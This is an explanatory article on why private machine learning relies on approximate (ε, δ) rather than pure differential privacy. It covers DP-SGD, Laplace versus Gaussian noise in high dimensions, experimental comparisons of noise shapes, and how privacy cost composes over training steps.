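# Why private machine learning uses approximate rather than pure differential privacy

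## What differential privacy guarantees and how a model is trained with it

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for computations on personal data. An algorithm meets the standard if one person's data can change the probabilities of its outputs only by a small amount, which the designer sets in advance. In machine learning, the algorithm is the training procedure and the output is the trained model. The pure form of the standard has one parameter, ε (epsilon), and the approximate form adds a second, δ (delta), which loosens this limit slightly. Nearly all neural networks trained with differential privacy have the approximate guarantee.

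Developers want such a guarantee because models retain more of their training data than they should. A hospital training a diagnostic model wants it to learn general patterns, such as the link between smoking and heart disease, but ordinary training may also encode the fact that one particular patient has heart disease. The tutorial *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* describes two attacks. In membership inference, an attacker uses a published model's predictions to find out whether a given person's record was in the training set. In training-data extraction, the attacker tries candidate records until one produces a strong membership signal. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that generative models also memorise details of their training data, so "synthetic" records sampled from them may be near-copies of real ones. High accuracy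 on unseen data does not rule out such leaks, because accuracy is an average over many people and the leaked record may belong to an outlier.

Deleting names does not solve the problem either. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes how researchers identified Netflix subscribers by matching "anonymised" viewing histories with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. Nobody can list in advance all the outside information an attacker might have. Differential privacy does not need such a list because its condition applies only to the algorithm.

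The condition still lets an analyst learn about the population. Suppose a medical study establishes that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises the premiums of a participant who smokes. The study has harmed him, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his record, and differential privacy limits only the effect of his record.

Dwork and Roth argue that any algorithm that meets the condition and still depends on its data must be random. If a deterministic algorithm gives different outputs on two datasets, then changing the first dataset into the second one row at a time must change the output at some step. An attacker who knows all the other rows then learns something for certain about the row changed at that step.

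### Neighbouring datasets

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. Privacy guarantees can be compared only if "record" and "differ" are defined precisely.

A record may be a single training example or everything that one user contributed. Suppose a bank trains a model on customers' conversations with an assistant. If each conversation is a record, the guarantee may fail to protect an account number that a customer typed in thirty of them. User-level privacy treats all thirty conversations as one record. In practice, it protects each account, which doesn't always correspond to one person, since some people hold two accounts and some families share one.

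Adjacent datasets can differ in several ways. Under add-or-remove adjacency, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) says this definition is popular partly because it naturally matches a user opting out of training, but is somewhat inconvenient for model training because the two datasets have different sizes. The paper therefore uses zero-out adjacency, which keeps the sizes equal by replacing the record with a blank. Replace-one adjacency replaces it with any other record.

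The strength of a guarantee with a given ε depends on the definition of adjacency. If a sum is taken over values between −1 and 1, adding or removing a value changes it by at most 1, while replacing −1 with +1 changes it by 2. In *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, Steinke and Steinke (2025) treat a replacement as two changes, a removal and an addition. A guarantee with ε = 1 under replace-one adjacency is therefore roughly twice as strong as one with ε = 1 under add-or-remove adjacency.

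### The pure and the approximate definition

Let M be a randomised algorithm, let D and D′ be any two neighbouring datasets, and let S be any set of possible outputs, for instance all models that would classify a certain scan as cancerous. M satisfies pure differential privacy, or ε-DP, if in every such case

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices, since the data are fixed. Because D and D′ can be swapped, the inequality limits how much one record can raise or lower the probability of any event. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data. Changing one record can make an event at most 1.11 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.72 times as likely at ε = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at ε = 10. For example, if a person has a 1% chance of being harmed by the released model when her record is left out of the training data, including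 it can raise that chance to at most 2.7% at ε = 1.

Analysts who release simple database statistics usually choose ε below 1. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that deep learning practitioners accept values up to about 10.

Approximate differential privacy, or (ε, δ)-DP, has the same form with one extra term:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Practitioners usually set δ, a number between 0 and 1, below one divided by the number of records. Setting δ = 0 gives pure differential privacy. The extra term matters most for rare events. If an event has probability zero on D′, pure privacy requires it to have probability zero on D too, whereas approximate privacy lets it occur on D with probability up to δ.

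Both definitions date from 2006. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Cynthia Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, proposed pure differential privacy under the name ε-indistinguishability. Dwork and another group of co-authors published the relaxed version the same year.

### Privacy loss

The definitions speak of sets of outputs. An attacker, however, sees one particular output o and asks which of two neighbouring datasets produced it. The privacy loss measures how far that output tips the balance:

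L(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ).

For continuous outputs, such as model weights, probability densities replace probabilities. The loss is positive when o is more likely on D and negative when o is more likely on D′. Seeing o multiplies an attacker's odds that the dataset is D rather than D′ by e^L. Because the algorithm draws o at random, the loss L is a random variable, and two runs on the same data can leak different amounts.

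Pure privacy holds exactly when the loss lies between −ε and ε for every output and every pair of neighbours. If pure privacy holds, applying the definition to a set S that contains only the output o bounds the ratio at o by e^ε. Conversely, if the ratio is at most e^ε at every output, adding up the outputs in any set S preserves the bound. Dwork and colleagues wrote their original definition as a bound on the logarithm of this ratio.

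Approximate privacy puts no such ceiling on the loss. It holds, for example, whenever the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. In that case, the event that the output lands in S splits into two parts. The part where the loss is at most ε has probability at most e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], and the rest has probability at most δ. In the second part, the loss may be slightly above ε or infinite.

### An example with two coins

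Randomised response, a survey technique for asking about embarrassing or illegal behaviour, is older than differential privacy and satisfies the pure definition. As Dwork and Roth describe it, each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Her answer is therefore true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

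A respondent who has the property in question says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who lacks it says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the corresponding ratio for "no" is 1/3. For neighbouring datasets that differ only in her true status, the privacy loss is therefore either ln 3 or −ln 3, about 1.10 in size, and the procedure satisfies pure privacy with ε = ln 3. If she has the property, the loss is ln 3 with probability 3/4 and −ln 3 with probability 1/4. An interviewer who initially thought she had a 50% chance of having the property can be 75% sure after a "yes", and neither answer can make him more certain than that.

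The analyst can still estimate the fraction p of respondents who have the property. The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so the analyst doubles the observed share and subtracts 1/2. For example, 400 "yes" answers from 1,000 people give an estimate of 30%.

### Post-processing and groups

The post-processing property follows from the definitions. It says that nobody can weaken the guarantee by computing on the output, as long as the computation does not use the private data again. If f is a deterministic function and S a set of its results, then f(M(D)) falls in S exactly when M(D) falls in the set T of outputs that f maps into S, and the definition's inequality already applies to T. A randomized f is a random choice among deterministic functions, so the result holds for it too. Anyone can therefore query a privately trained model, compress it or generate text with it, and the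 same ε and δ still hold.

Group privacy extends a one-record guarantee to k records that change together, such as the records of a family. For pure privacy the factor simply compounds: on two datasets that differ in k records, the probability of any event differs by a factor of at most e^(kε). For approximate privacy, as Steinke and Steinke state it,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

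The formula follows from changing D into D′ one record at a time. Each step introduces a factor of e^ε and a new δ, which is multiplied by the factors from earlier steps. The δ terms add up to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), a geometric series whose sum is the last term above.

That term grows quickly with k. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it is 0.95 at k = 12 and exceeds 1 at k = 13. The inequality then rules nothing out, because no probability exceeds 1. Under pure privacy with ε = 1, an output's probabilities on the two datasets can differ by a factor of at most about 440,000 at k = 13. This bound is weak, but it still means that any output possible on one dataset is possible on the other.

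The guarantee should weaken somewhat as the group it covers grows. Dwork and Roth remark that a survey's answers ought to change if all its cancer patients were replaced with healthy teenagers. But the weakening can be severe for developers who want to protect users who each contribute many examples. In their 2023 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues consider a model with an example-level guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴, where each user can contribute up to 20 examples. The implied user-level guarantee has ε = 40, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. They suggest a lower cap on examples per user, or training methods that protect users directly.

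### Sensitivity

Most private algorithms compute a quantity and add random noise to it. The noise has to hide the largest change that one record can make to the quantity, which is called its sensitivity. For a function f that turns a dataset into a vector of d numbers, the ℓ1 sensitivity is the maximum of ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖₁ over all neighbouring datasets D and D′, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. The ℓ2 sensitivity is the same maximum with ‖·‖₂, the Euclidean length. Laplace noise gives pure privacy and scales with ℓ1 sensitivity, while Gaussian noise gives only approximate privacy and scales with ℓ2 sensitivity.

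A count of records changes by 1 when somebody joins, so its ℓ1 and ℓ2 sensitivities are both 1. Replacing a record in a histogram takes one from one bin and adds one to another, so the ℓ1 sensitivity is 2 and the ℓ2 sensitivity is √2, however many bins there are. The ℓ1 sensitivity is much larger than the ℓ2 sensitivity when a record changes many coordinates a little. If it moves each of 10,000 coordinates by 0.01, the ℓ2 change is 1 and the ℓ1 change is 100.

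Sensitivity is a worst case over all possible datasets, and for some quantities it has no limit. This is true of a sum of unbounded numbers, because a new record could be arbitrarily large. The same is true of the gradient of a neural network's loss (the vector that gives how the error changes with each parameter), so private training has to impose a limit.

### One step of DP-SGD

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes DP-SGD, which became the usual way to train neural networks privately. DP-SGD adds noise during stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly estimates the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters against it. The paper explains that adding noise only to the finished parameters fails for deep networks, because no one has a useful bound on how much those parameters depend on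 a single example, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Others had tried noisy gradient descent before, mainly on simpler models.

A DP-SGD step starts from the current parameters θ and a training set of N examples.

1. Draw a random batch. Each example enters independently with probability L/N, so the batch has L examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example x in the batch, which gives one vector g(x) per example.
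3. Clip each vector to a fixed maximum norm C by replacing g(x) with g(x)/max(1, ‖g(x)‖₂/C). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The noise multiplier σ sets how strong the privacy is.
6. Divide by L and update the parameters: θ ← θ − η · (noisy average), where η is the learning rate.

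Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum in step 4 by a vector of length at most C. The ℓ2 sensitivity is therefore C for any network, and the noise in step 5 is proportional to it. Many developers also clip gradients in ordinary training, but only after averaging them. That keeps the update stable without limiting how much one example contributes to it, so DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient separately. Computing these separate gradients is the slowest part of the algorithm, because common software is built to compute only their sum.

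Random sampling in step 1 strengthens the guarantee because any given example is absent from most batches. Many training pipelines instead shuffle the data and work through it in order, even though their privacy analysis assumes independent sampling. Abadi and colleagues did this for efficiency. A full run repeats the training step thousands of times on the same data. A procedure called an accountant uses composition rules to combine the guarantees of the individual steps into one (ε, δ) for the run.

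The usual analysis treats the entire sequence of noisy gradients as the algorithm's output. Anyone who has that sequence, the random starting parameters and the learning rate can reconstruct every intermediate model, so by post-processing the guarantee covers all of them as well as the final one. A developer can therefore publish every checkpoint without weakening the guarantee. The protection holds even against an attacker who knows the training procedure, can read the model's parameters and controls all the training data except the example being protected.

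The guarantee does not cover other things the developer computes from the private data. Ponomareva and colleagues list the usual gaps in their 2023 guide: building a tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) from the same private text, choosing the learning rate and other settings through repeated trial runs, and using batch normalisation, a network layer that rescales each example using the others in its batch. This layer lets one example alter the gradients of other examples in the batch, so clipping each gradient no longer bounds that example's influence.

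### The puzzle

Pure differential privacy, available since 2006, is a stronger and simpler guarantee than the approximate version. It has one parameter to choose and explain, it caps the privacy loss for every output, and it still constrains the algorithm when many records change at once. Yet the 2023 guide found that almost all work on private training of complex models uses the approximate definition, and the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD cannot satisfy the pure one at any setting of σ. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing*, report a widespread belief that the relaxation is a "necessary evil". They dispute this for many tasks, where they attribute the poor results of pure methods to a shortage of good algorithms rather than a fundamental barrier. For deep learning, though, they too regard noisy gradient descent as by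 far the strongest approach.

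## Why pure privacy needs more noise per gradient as models grow

Much of the case for approximate privacy comes from how much noise a single gradient needs. Suppose a developer adds up the clipped gradients of a batch, adds noise and releases the result once. Under pure privacy, the noise in each coordinate has to grow with the number of parameters in the model, while under approximate privacy with a small δ it can stay the same for a model of any size.

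### Laplace noise and its cap

The usual way to release a number with pure privacy is the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise z with density proportional to exp(−|z|/b). The density falls by a factor of e with each further distance b from zero, and the noise has standard deviation √2·b.

Suppose a hospital releases a count of its diabetic patients with Laplace noise of scale b, and the true count is 100 on D and 99 on D′. An output of 105 requires noise of 5 on D and 6 on D′, so it is e^(1/b) times as likely on D. An output of 300 requires noise of 200 on D and 201 on D′, so the ratio is the same. Every output of 100 or more has this ratio, every output of 99 or less has its inverse, and the outputs in between have ratios between the two. The privacy loss therefore always lies between −1/b and 1/b, so the mechanism satisfies pure privacy with ε = 1/b.

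For a vector, the mechanism adds independent noise with the same b to each coordinate. If f(D) is the true answer, the loss at an output o is

L(o) = (‖o − f(D′)‖₁ − ‖o − f(D)‖₁) / b.

By the triangle inequality, the two norms differ by at most ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖₁, which is at most the ℓ1 sensitivity Δ₁. Setting b = Δ₁/ε therefore keeps the privacy loss within ε at every output.

### Gaussian noise and its missing cap

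The Gaussian mechanism adds normal noise with standard deviation σ, whose density is proportional to exp(−z²/(2σ²)). This density falls by a larger factor with each unit step away from zero. If the hospital uses σ = 4.84, an output of 105 has a privacy loss of 0.23. An output of 300 has a loss of 8.6, which means it is more than 5,000 times as likely on D as on D′.

In general, let v = f(D) − f(D′) and let z be the noise. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities gives

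L = ⟨z, v⟩/σ² + ‖v‖₂²/(2σ²),

where ⟨z, v⟩ is the inner product. The first term is linear in the noise. Normal noise has no upper limit, so the loss has none either. Whatever ε the developer picks, some outputs have a loss above it, and together they have a positive probability. A larger σ makes that probability smaller but never zero, so no amount of Gaussian noise achieves δ = 0. The lecture slides *Gaussian Noise Mechanism* give the reason in a phrase: the tails "drop off too fast". Heavy tails occasionally produce large errors, but they also keep an extreme output nearly as plausible on one dataset as on the other.

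The privacy loss of the Gaussian mechanism follows a normal distribution with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ, where μ = ‖v‖₂/σ. Approximate privacy allows this loss to be large in rare runs. For the hospital's count, μ is about 0.21, so the loss exceeds 1 in roughly one run in a million and exceeds 2 with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²².

The usual formula for the noise is σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, where Δ₂ is the ℓ2 sensitivity. At sensitivity 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives σ = 4.84. This is more noise than necessary, and solving the definition exactly gives a σ of about 3.73. Either way, σ grows without limit as δ approaches zero, but slowly. Cutting δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the formula's σ only from 4.84 to 6.82.

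### Where δ came from

Gaussian noise is part of the reason δ exists. The first strong results on answering database queries privately used Gaussian noise and a slightly different definition of privacy. To restate those results in terms of pure privacy, Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues added the term δ in *Our Data, Ourselves* (2006).

One record changes a sum by at most 1, so they compared the density of the noise at x and at x + 1. For noise with variance R, the ratio is exp(x/R + 1/(2R)), which is at most e^ε when x is at most εR − 1/2. They required the probability that the noise exceeds that value to be at most δ, which holds if R is at least 2 ln(2/δ)/ε². At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this gives a standard deviation of 4.94, close to the figure from today's formula.

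They did not present the relaxation as an improvement in privacy. They called two-sided exponential (Laplace) noise, which achieves δ = 0 in the same setting, "a more robust solution". They credited Gaussian noise with "somewhat better accuracy" at a given ε, because it concentrates more tightly around zero. At the values of δ that developers now use, however, Laplace noise is more accurate for a single sum. At ε = 1, its standard deviation is 1.41, well below the Gaussian figure. Gaussian noise gains its advantage when one record affects many numbers at once, as it does in a gradient.

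### A gradient with a million coordinates

Clipping in DP-SGD caps a gradient's ℓ2 norm at C, but its ℓ1 norm still depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over its d coordinates. For a gradient with ℓ2 norm C, the ℓ1 norm ranges from C, when only one coordinate is nonzero, to √d · C, when every coordinate has magnitude C/√d. A vector pointing in a random direction is close to this maximum, with an ℓ1 norm of about 0.8 · √d times its ℓ2 norm.

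Consider a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters, a clipping norm of C = 1, and a target of ε = 1. One example can change the sum of clipped gradients by up to 1,000 in the ℓ1 norm. The Laplace mechanism therefore needs a scale of b = 1,000, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1,414 to every coordinate. The same example changes the sum by at most 1 in the ℓ2 norm, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 4.84 suffices for δ = 10⁻⁵.

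Clipping in the ℓ1 norm does not remove the problem. Mohammady, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *LAP2* that Laplace noise of scale b on a gradient with an ℓ1 norm of at most C has a privacy loss of at most C/b. With C = 1, the noise falls to 1.41 per coordinate. But an evenly spread gradient with an ℓ2 length of 1 now has to shrink to 0.001, and the ratio of gradient to noise is the same as before. *LAP2* also compares the volumes of the two clipping regions to illustrate how severe ℓ1 clipping is. By its formula, the ℓ1 region fills 64% of the ℓ2 region in two dimensions and about 0.01% in ten. Volume is only a rough guide, because real gradients do not fill the region evenly, and a gradient concentrated in a few coordinates loses little under ℓ1 clipping.

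A pure mechanism that uses the ℓ2 norm instead of the ℓ1 norm still needs more noise per coordinate as the number of parameters d grows. Its noise has a density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖₂/C). The privacy loss is ε(‖o − f(D′)‖₂ − ‖o − f(D)‖₂)/C, which is at most ε by the triangle inequality, so the mechanism is purely private for ℓ2-clipped gradients. To sample the noise, a program picks a uniformly random direction and a length from a Gamma distribution with shape d and mean dC/ε. In the example, the noise vector has a length of about a million, or about 1,000 per coordinate.

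Spherical noise is therefore only √2 times smaller than Laplace noise. *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2015) proves that this spherical density has the smallest mean-squared error of any noise that gives pure privacy under the ℓ2 norm, as long as the noise does not depend on the data. The ℓ1 norm accounts for a factor of √2 in the extra noise, and requiring δ = 0 accounts for the rest. The theorem covers only methods that add noise to a true answer, so another kind of algorithm might still avoid the extra error.

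The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate for C = 1 and ε = 1. The Gaussian column uses the usual formula.

| Parameters | Laplace, δ = 0 | Spherical, δ = 0 | Gaussian, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 4.84 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 10.0 | 4.84 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 100 | 4.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 1,000 | 4.84 |

More data can compensate, because training uses the average gradient, and the noise in an average shrinks in proportion to the number of examples. With a million parameters, the best noise for pure privacy requires about 200 times as many examples as Gaussian noise for the average to be equally noisy, and with a billion parameters, about 6,500 times as many.

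### Why the cost disappears when δ is above zero

The extra noise protects against events that practically never happen. Take the Laplace mechanism with b = 1,000 and an example whose gradient is 0.001 in each of the million coordinates. Each coordinate moves the privacy loss by about one millionth, upwards if the noise there has the same sign as the gradient and downwards otherwise. The loss reaches its cap of 1, the privacy budget, only if all million signs agree, which has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000). In an ordinary run the signs nearly cancel and the loss is around 0.001, a thousand times smaller than the budget.

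The same thing happens with Gaussian noise. With σ = 4.84, the noise vector has a length of about 4,840, but in a million dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. The privacy loss depends only on the noise component along the example's gradient, which is usually no more than a few times 4.84. If the entire noise vector pointed along the gradient, the loss would be about 207, and it would be larger for a longer noise vector. Pure privacy has to cover this case. Approximate privacy can let δ cover it, because its probability is far below 10⁻⁵.

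Laplace noise can also be small if δ is above zero. *Count on Your Elders* (2024) proves an (ε, δ) guarantee for independent Laplace noise scaled to the ℓ2 sensitivity. The proof treats each coordinate as a separate pure mechanism and combines them with a composition theorem that accounts for cancellation among their privacy losses. The variance exceeds that of Gaussian noise by only a constant factor whenever ε is at most ln(1/δ), and the factor approaches 2 as ε approaches zero. The same noise also satisfies pure privacy, but with a large ε unless the ℓ1 sensitivity is small. In the million-parameter example, Laplace noise with twice the Gaussian variance has b = 4.84, so its pure guarantee is ε = 207, which would allow an output to be about 10⁹⁰ times likelier on one dataset than on its neighbour.

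Earlier authors used spherical noise mainly for objective perturbation, a training method that adds a random term to the function being minimised, and they analysed the noise only under pure privacy. *Approximate Differential Privacy of the ℓ2 Mechanism* (2025) analyses it with δ above zero.

When a small δ is allowed, the shape of the noise distribution matters little in high dimensions. *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering* (2021) proves that a large class of noise distributions behave like Gaussian noise when the dimension is high, because the total privacy loss is a sum of many small contributions. Within that class, Gaussian noise has the best trade-off between privacy and accuracy, including the constant factor. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2026) proves that, as the dimension tends to infinity, no additive noise with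 the same mean-squared error achieves a smaller δ than Gaussian noise at the same ε, provided that δ is below a certain threshold. Numerical checks indicate that the result covers δ up to at least 10⁻³, which includes the values used in practice.

### Experiments with other kinds of noise

Several teams have replaced the Gaussian noise in private training. All their guarantees have δ above zero, so the experiments test the noise shape and the choice of clipping norm rather than pure privacy for a whole training run.

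Song, Steinke and colleagues (2021) ran a clean test of the effect of dimension in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on Cod-RNA, a biological dataset with 59,535 training examples and nine features. They padded each example with zeros to as many as 50,000 features. The zeros carry no information, so a classifier trained without privacy scores the same at every size. They compared two versions of DP-SGD, one with Gaussian noise and the other with noise that has a uniformly random direction and a Gamma-distributed length. Both had ε ≈ 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ over the whole run. They tuned the learning rate separately for each setting and ran each setting five times.

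As the dimension grew, accuracy stayed flat with Gaussian noise but fell with spherical noise, because only the spherical noise grew in each coordinate. Relative to the largest possible gradient, the Gaussian noise was 0.63 per coordinate at every size. The spherical noise had a scale of 0.57, which works out at about 1.8 per coordinate with nine features and 127 with 50,000, so padding increased the noise on the nine features that mattered. Each spherical step was purely private before the accounting introduced δ, so the comparison directly measures how much accuracy is lost by requiring pure privacy at each step. The flat Gaussian curve is a best case, though. For linear models of this kind, Song and colleagues prove that the error depends on the rank of the feature matrix, roughly the number of independent features, and padding doesn't change the rank. In a neural network, the extra parameters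 usually contribute to the model's predictions.

Mohammady and colleagues tested Laplace noise on neural networks. Their method, LAP2, clips each gradient to an ℓ2 norm of at most C, adds independent Laplace noise and computes an (ε, δ) guarantee. To bound the privacy loss for any gradient, they replace the gradient with a fixed vector whose i-th entry is C(√i − √(i−1)). The first k entries of this vector add up to √k · C, the largest sum that any k coordinates of a clipped gradient can have. The table compares the test accuracy, in per cent, of LAP2, ordinary DP-SGD and Laplace noise after ℓ1 clipping.

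| Task | ε | Gaussian | Laplace, ℓ1 clipping | LAP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.42 | 97.27 | 51.82 | 96.82 |
| MNIST | 0.13 | 87.44 | 10.40 | 78.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 96.90 | 47.04 | 98.18 |
| SST-2 | 0.54 | 87.16 | 48.97 | 87.88 |
| QNLI | 0.52 | 80.41 | 49.97 | 60.87 |

For MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the team trained a small network of about 26,000 parameters from scratch. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, for both SST-2, where the task is to classify a sentence as positive or negative, and QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

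Laplace noise with ℓ1 clipping did no better than guessing on the two language tasks (about 50% accuracy) and on MNIST at ε = 0.13 (about 10%). LAP2 recovered most of the lost accuracy by scaling the noise to the ℓ2 norm and accepting δ = 10⁻⁵ in the vision runs. That noise would give almost no protection under the pure definition. At ε = 3.42 on MNIST, LAP2's first-order formula gives a noise scale b of about 0.65 · C, where C is the clipping threshold. A single step would then satisfy pure privacy only with an ε of roughly 250, and the run has 5,860 steps.

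The comparison between LAP2 and Gaussian noise is less settled. LAP2 trailed on MNIST at every ε and led by about one point on CIFAR-10. On QNLI at ε = 0.52 it was almost 20 points behind, although Mohammady and colleagues write that it consistently matches or outperforms Gaussian noise on the language tasks. On SST-2 it scored 83.32% at ε = 1.16 and 89.14% at the stricter ε of 0.91, which suggests that the results vary a good deal between runs. The researchers acknowledge that their bound becomes loose when it sums over millions of coordinates and recommend LAP2 for small and medium-sized models, but its best results against Gaussian noise came from large pretrained models.

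Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make stronger claims for a related method, PLRV-O. The scale b of its Laplace noise is random, with 1/b following a Gamma distribution, so the developer can tune two parameters instead of one. The method clips in the ℓ2 norm and has a δ of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10. At ε ≈ 0.5, a fine-tuned vision transformer reached 94.03% on CIFAR-10 with PLRV-O and 83.93% with Gaussian noise. At ε ≈ 0.2, RoBERTa-large reached 92.20% on SST-2 with PLRV-O and 50.25% with Gaussian noise. Laplace noise with ℓ1 clipping again stayed near 50% on the language tasks.

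PLRV-O's ten-point lead over Gaussian noise is hard to reconcile with the theorems on high-dimensional noise, even though those theorems are asymptotic. A weak Gaussian baseline is a more likely explanation. The LAP2 and PLRV-O teams share most of their members, and both fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 at ε ≈ 0.5. In the LAP2 experiments, the model trained with Gaussian noise reached 96.90% accuracy, 13 points above the PLRV-O baseline and also above PLRV-O itself. The training settings differed, with 900 steps in one and 250 in the other, and such choices evidently matter more here than the shape of the noise.

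Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, tested the shape of the noise more systematically. They used noise with density proportional to exp(−|z|^β/σ), which is Laplace at β = 1 and Gaussian at β = 2, and clipped gradients in the matching ℓβ norm. For β between 1 and 2, this matching makes the privacy accounting independent of the number of parameters. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), a small network on census records, and a text model with about a million parameters on film reviews. All runs used δ = 10⁻⁶.

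Gaussian noise did at least as well as every other shape between the two. On CIFAR-10, β = 2 gave the best accuracy at each of ε = 1, 2 and 3, with 63.7%, 67.7% and 69.4%. They could not test β above 2 in DP-SGD, because the accounting would then depend on the dimension and become too slow. They also sampled the noise independently for each coordinate, and they suggest that sampling it jointly might improve the results for β below 2.

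Rinberg and colleagues describe the overall effect of β on accuracy as modest, but accuracy collapsed with ℓ1-clipped Laplace noise in the LAP2 experiments. Rinberg and colleagues tuned the other settings separately for each β, whereas Mohammady and colleagues list one clipping threshold and one learning rate per dataset. Poor tuning may therefore explain part of the collapse.

### Counts and histograms

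Lin and colleagues dispute that pure methods are generally less accurate. Their first example is the private histogram, which reports how many people fall into each bin. For histograms, Laplace noise has a smaller variance than Gaussian noise at the same ε, unless δ is too large to be meaningful.

Unlike in a gradient, each person affects very few of the numbers in a histogram. Adding a person raises one bin by 1, so the ℓ1 and ℓ2 sensitivities are both 1 even if the histogram has a million bins. At ε = 1, Laplace noise then has a variance of 2 per bin, while Gaussian noise calibrated exactly for δ = 10⁻⁵ has a variance of about 14. The two variances are equal only at a δ of about 0.04, which is 4,000 times as large. Under replace-one adjacency, the sensitivities are 2 and √2, the variances become 8 and 28, and the break-even δ is about 0.007, so the pure Laplace mechanism is still both more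 private and more accurate at δ = 10⁻⁵.

The advantage of Laplace noise shrinks as each person affects more numbers. Suppose each person can change k separate counts by 1 each. At ε = 1, the standard deviation is √2 · k for Laplace noise and 3.73 · √k for Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁵, so Gaussian noise is smaller once k reaches about 7. A hospital that publishes how many patients it has in each age group should use Laplace noise, because each patient is in only one group. If it publishes the prevalence of 500 conditions, any of which a patient may have, it would need about 8.5 times as much noise with the Laplace mechanism as with the Gaussian one.

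Some private learning methods add noise to counts rather than gradients, and for them the choice of noise hardly matters. In one such method, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a developer splits the private data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and has the models vote on the labels of public examples. The developer adds noise to the vote counts and trains a final model on the winning labels. Rinberg and colleagues reused the recorded votes of 250 voting models on MNIST and SVHN, with 10,000 vote histograms per dataset and only ten bins per histogram, one for each digit. At equal privacy, the winning labels were about equally accurate for every β from 1 to 2.5, a range that includes both Laplace and Gaussian noise.

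## How privacy cost adds up over thousands of training steps

A training run releases thousands of noisy gradients computed from the same records, and the privacy guarantee has to cover all of them together. Releases that look harmless individually can reveal a secret in combination. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes an employer who sees a regularly updated count of staff receiving cancer treatment and notices that it rose on the day a particular person joined. Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss, which grows in proportion to the number of steps under pure privacy but roughly with the square root of that number under approximate privacy.

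### Pure costs add in full

Suppose each of k steps uses fresh noise and satisfies pure privacy with parameter ε₀. The probability of a sequence of outputs is the product of the probabilities at each step. Moving to a neighbouring dataset multiplies each of these probabilities by at most e^(ε₀), so it multiplies their product by at most e^(kε₀). The sequence therefore satisfies pure privacy with ε = kε₀. This result is called basic composition, and it also holds when each step depends on the earlier outputs, as in training, where every gradient depends on the parameters from the previous steps.

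No smaller pure total is valid in general, as a version of the coin-flipping survey shows. One person answers the same yes-or-no question 10,000 times, each time telling the truth with probability 0.5025 and lying otherwise. The ratio of 0.5025 to 0.4975 is e^0.01, so each answer satisfies pure privacy with ε₀ = 0.01, and basic composition gives ε = 100 for all 10,000 answers.

That total is exact. If she tells the truth all 10,000 times, each answer adds 0.01 to the privacy loss, which reaches 100. The probability of this is 0.5025 to the power 10,000, or about 10⁻²⁹⁸⁹. If her true answer were the opposite, the same string of answers would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰³². The ratio of the two probabilities is e^100, so no ε below 100 satisfies the pure definition. Nobody will ever see this string of answers, but the definition applies to every output with positive probability.

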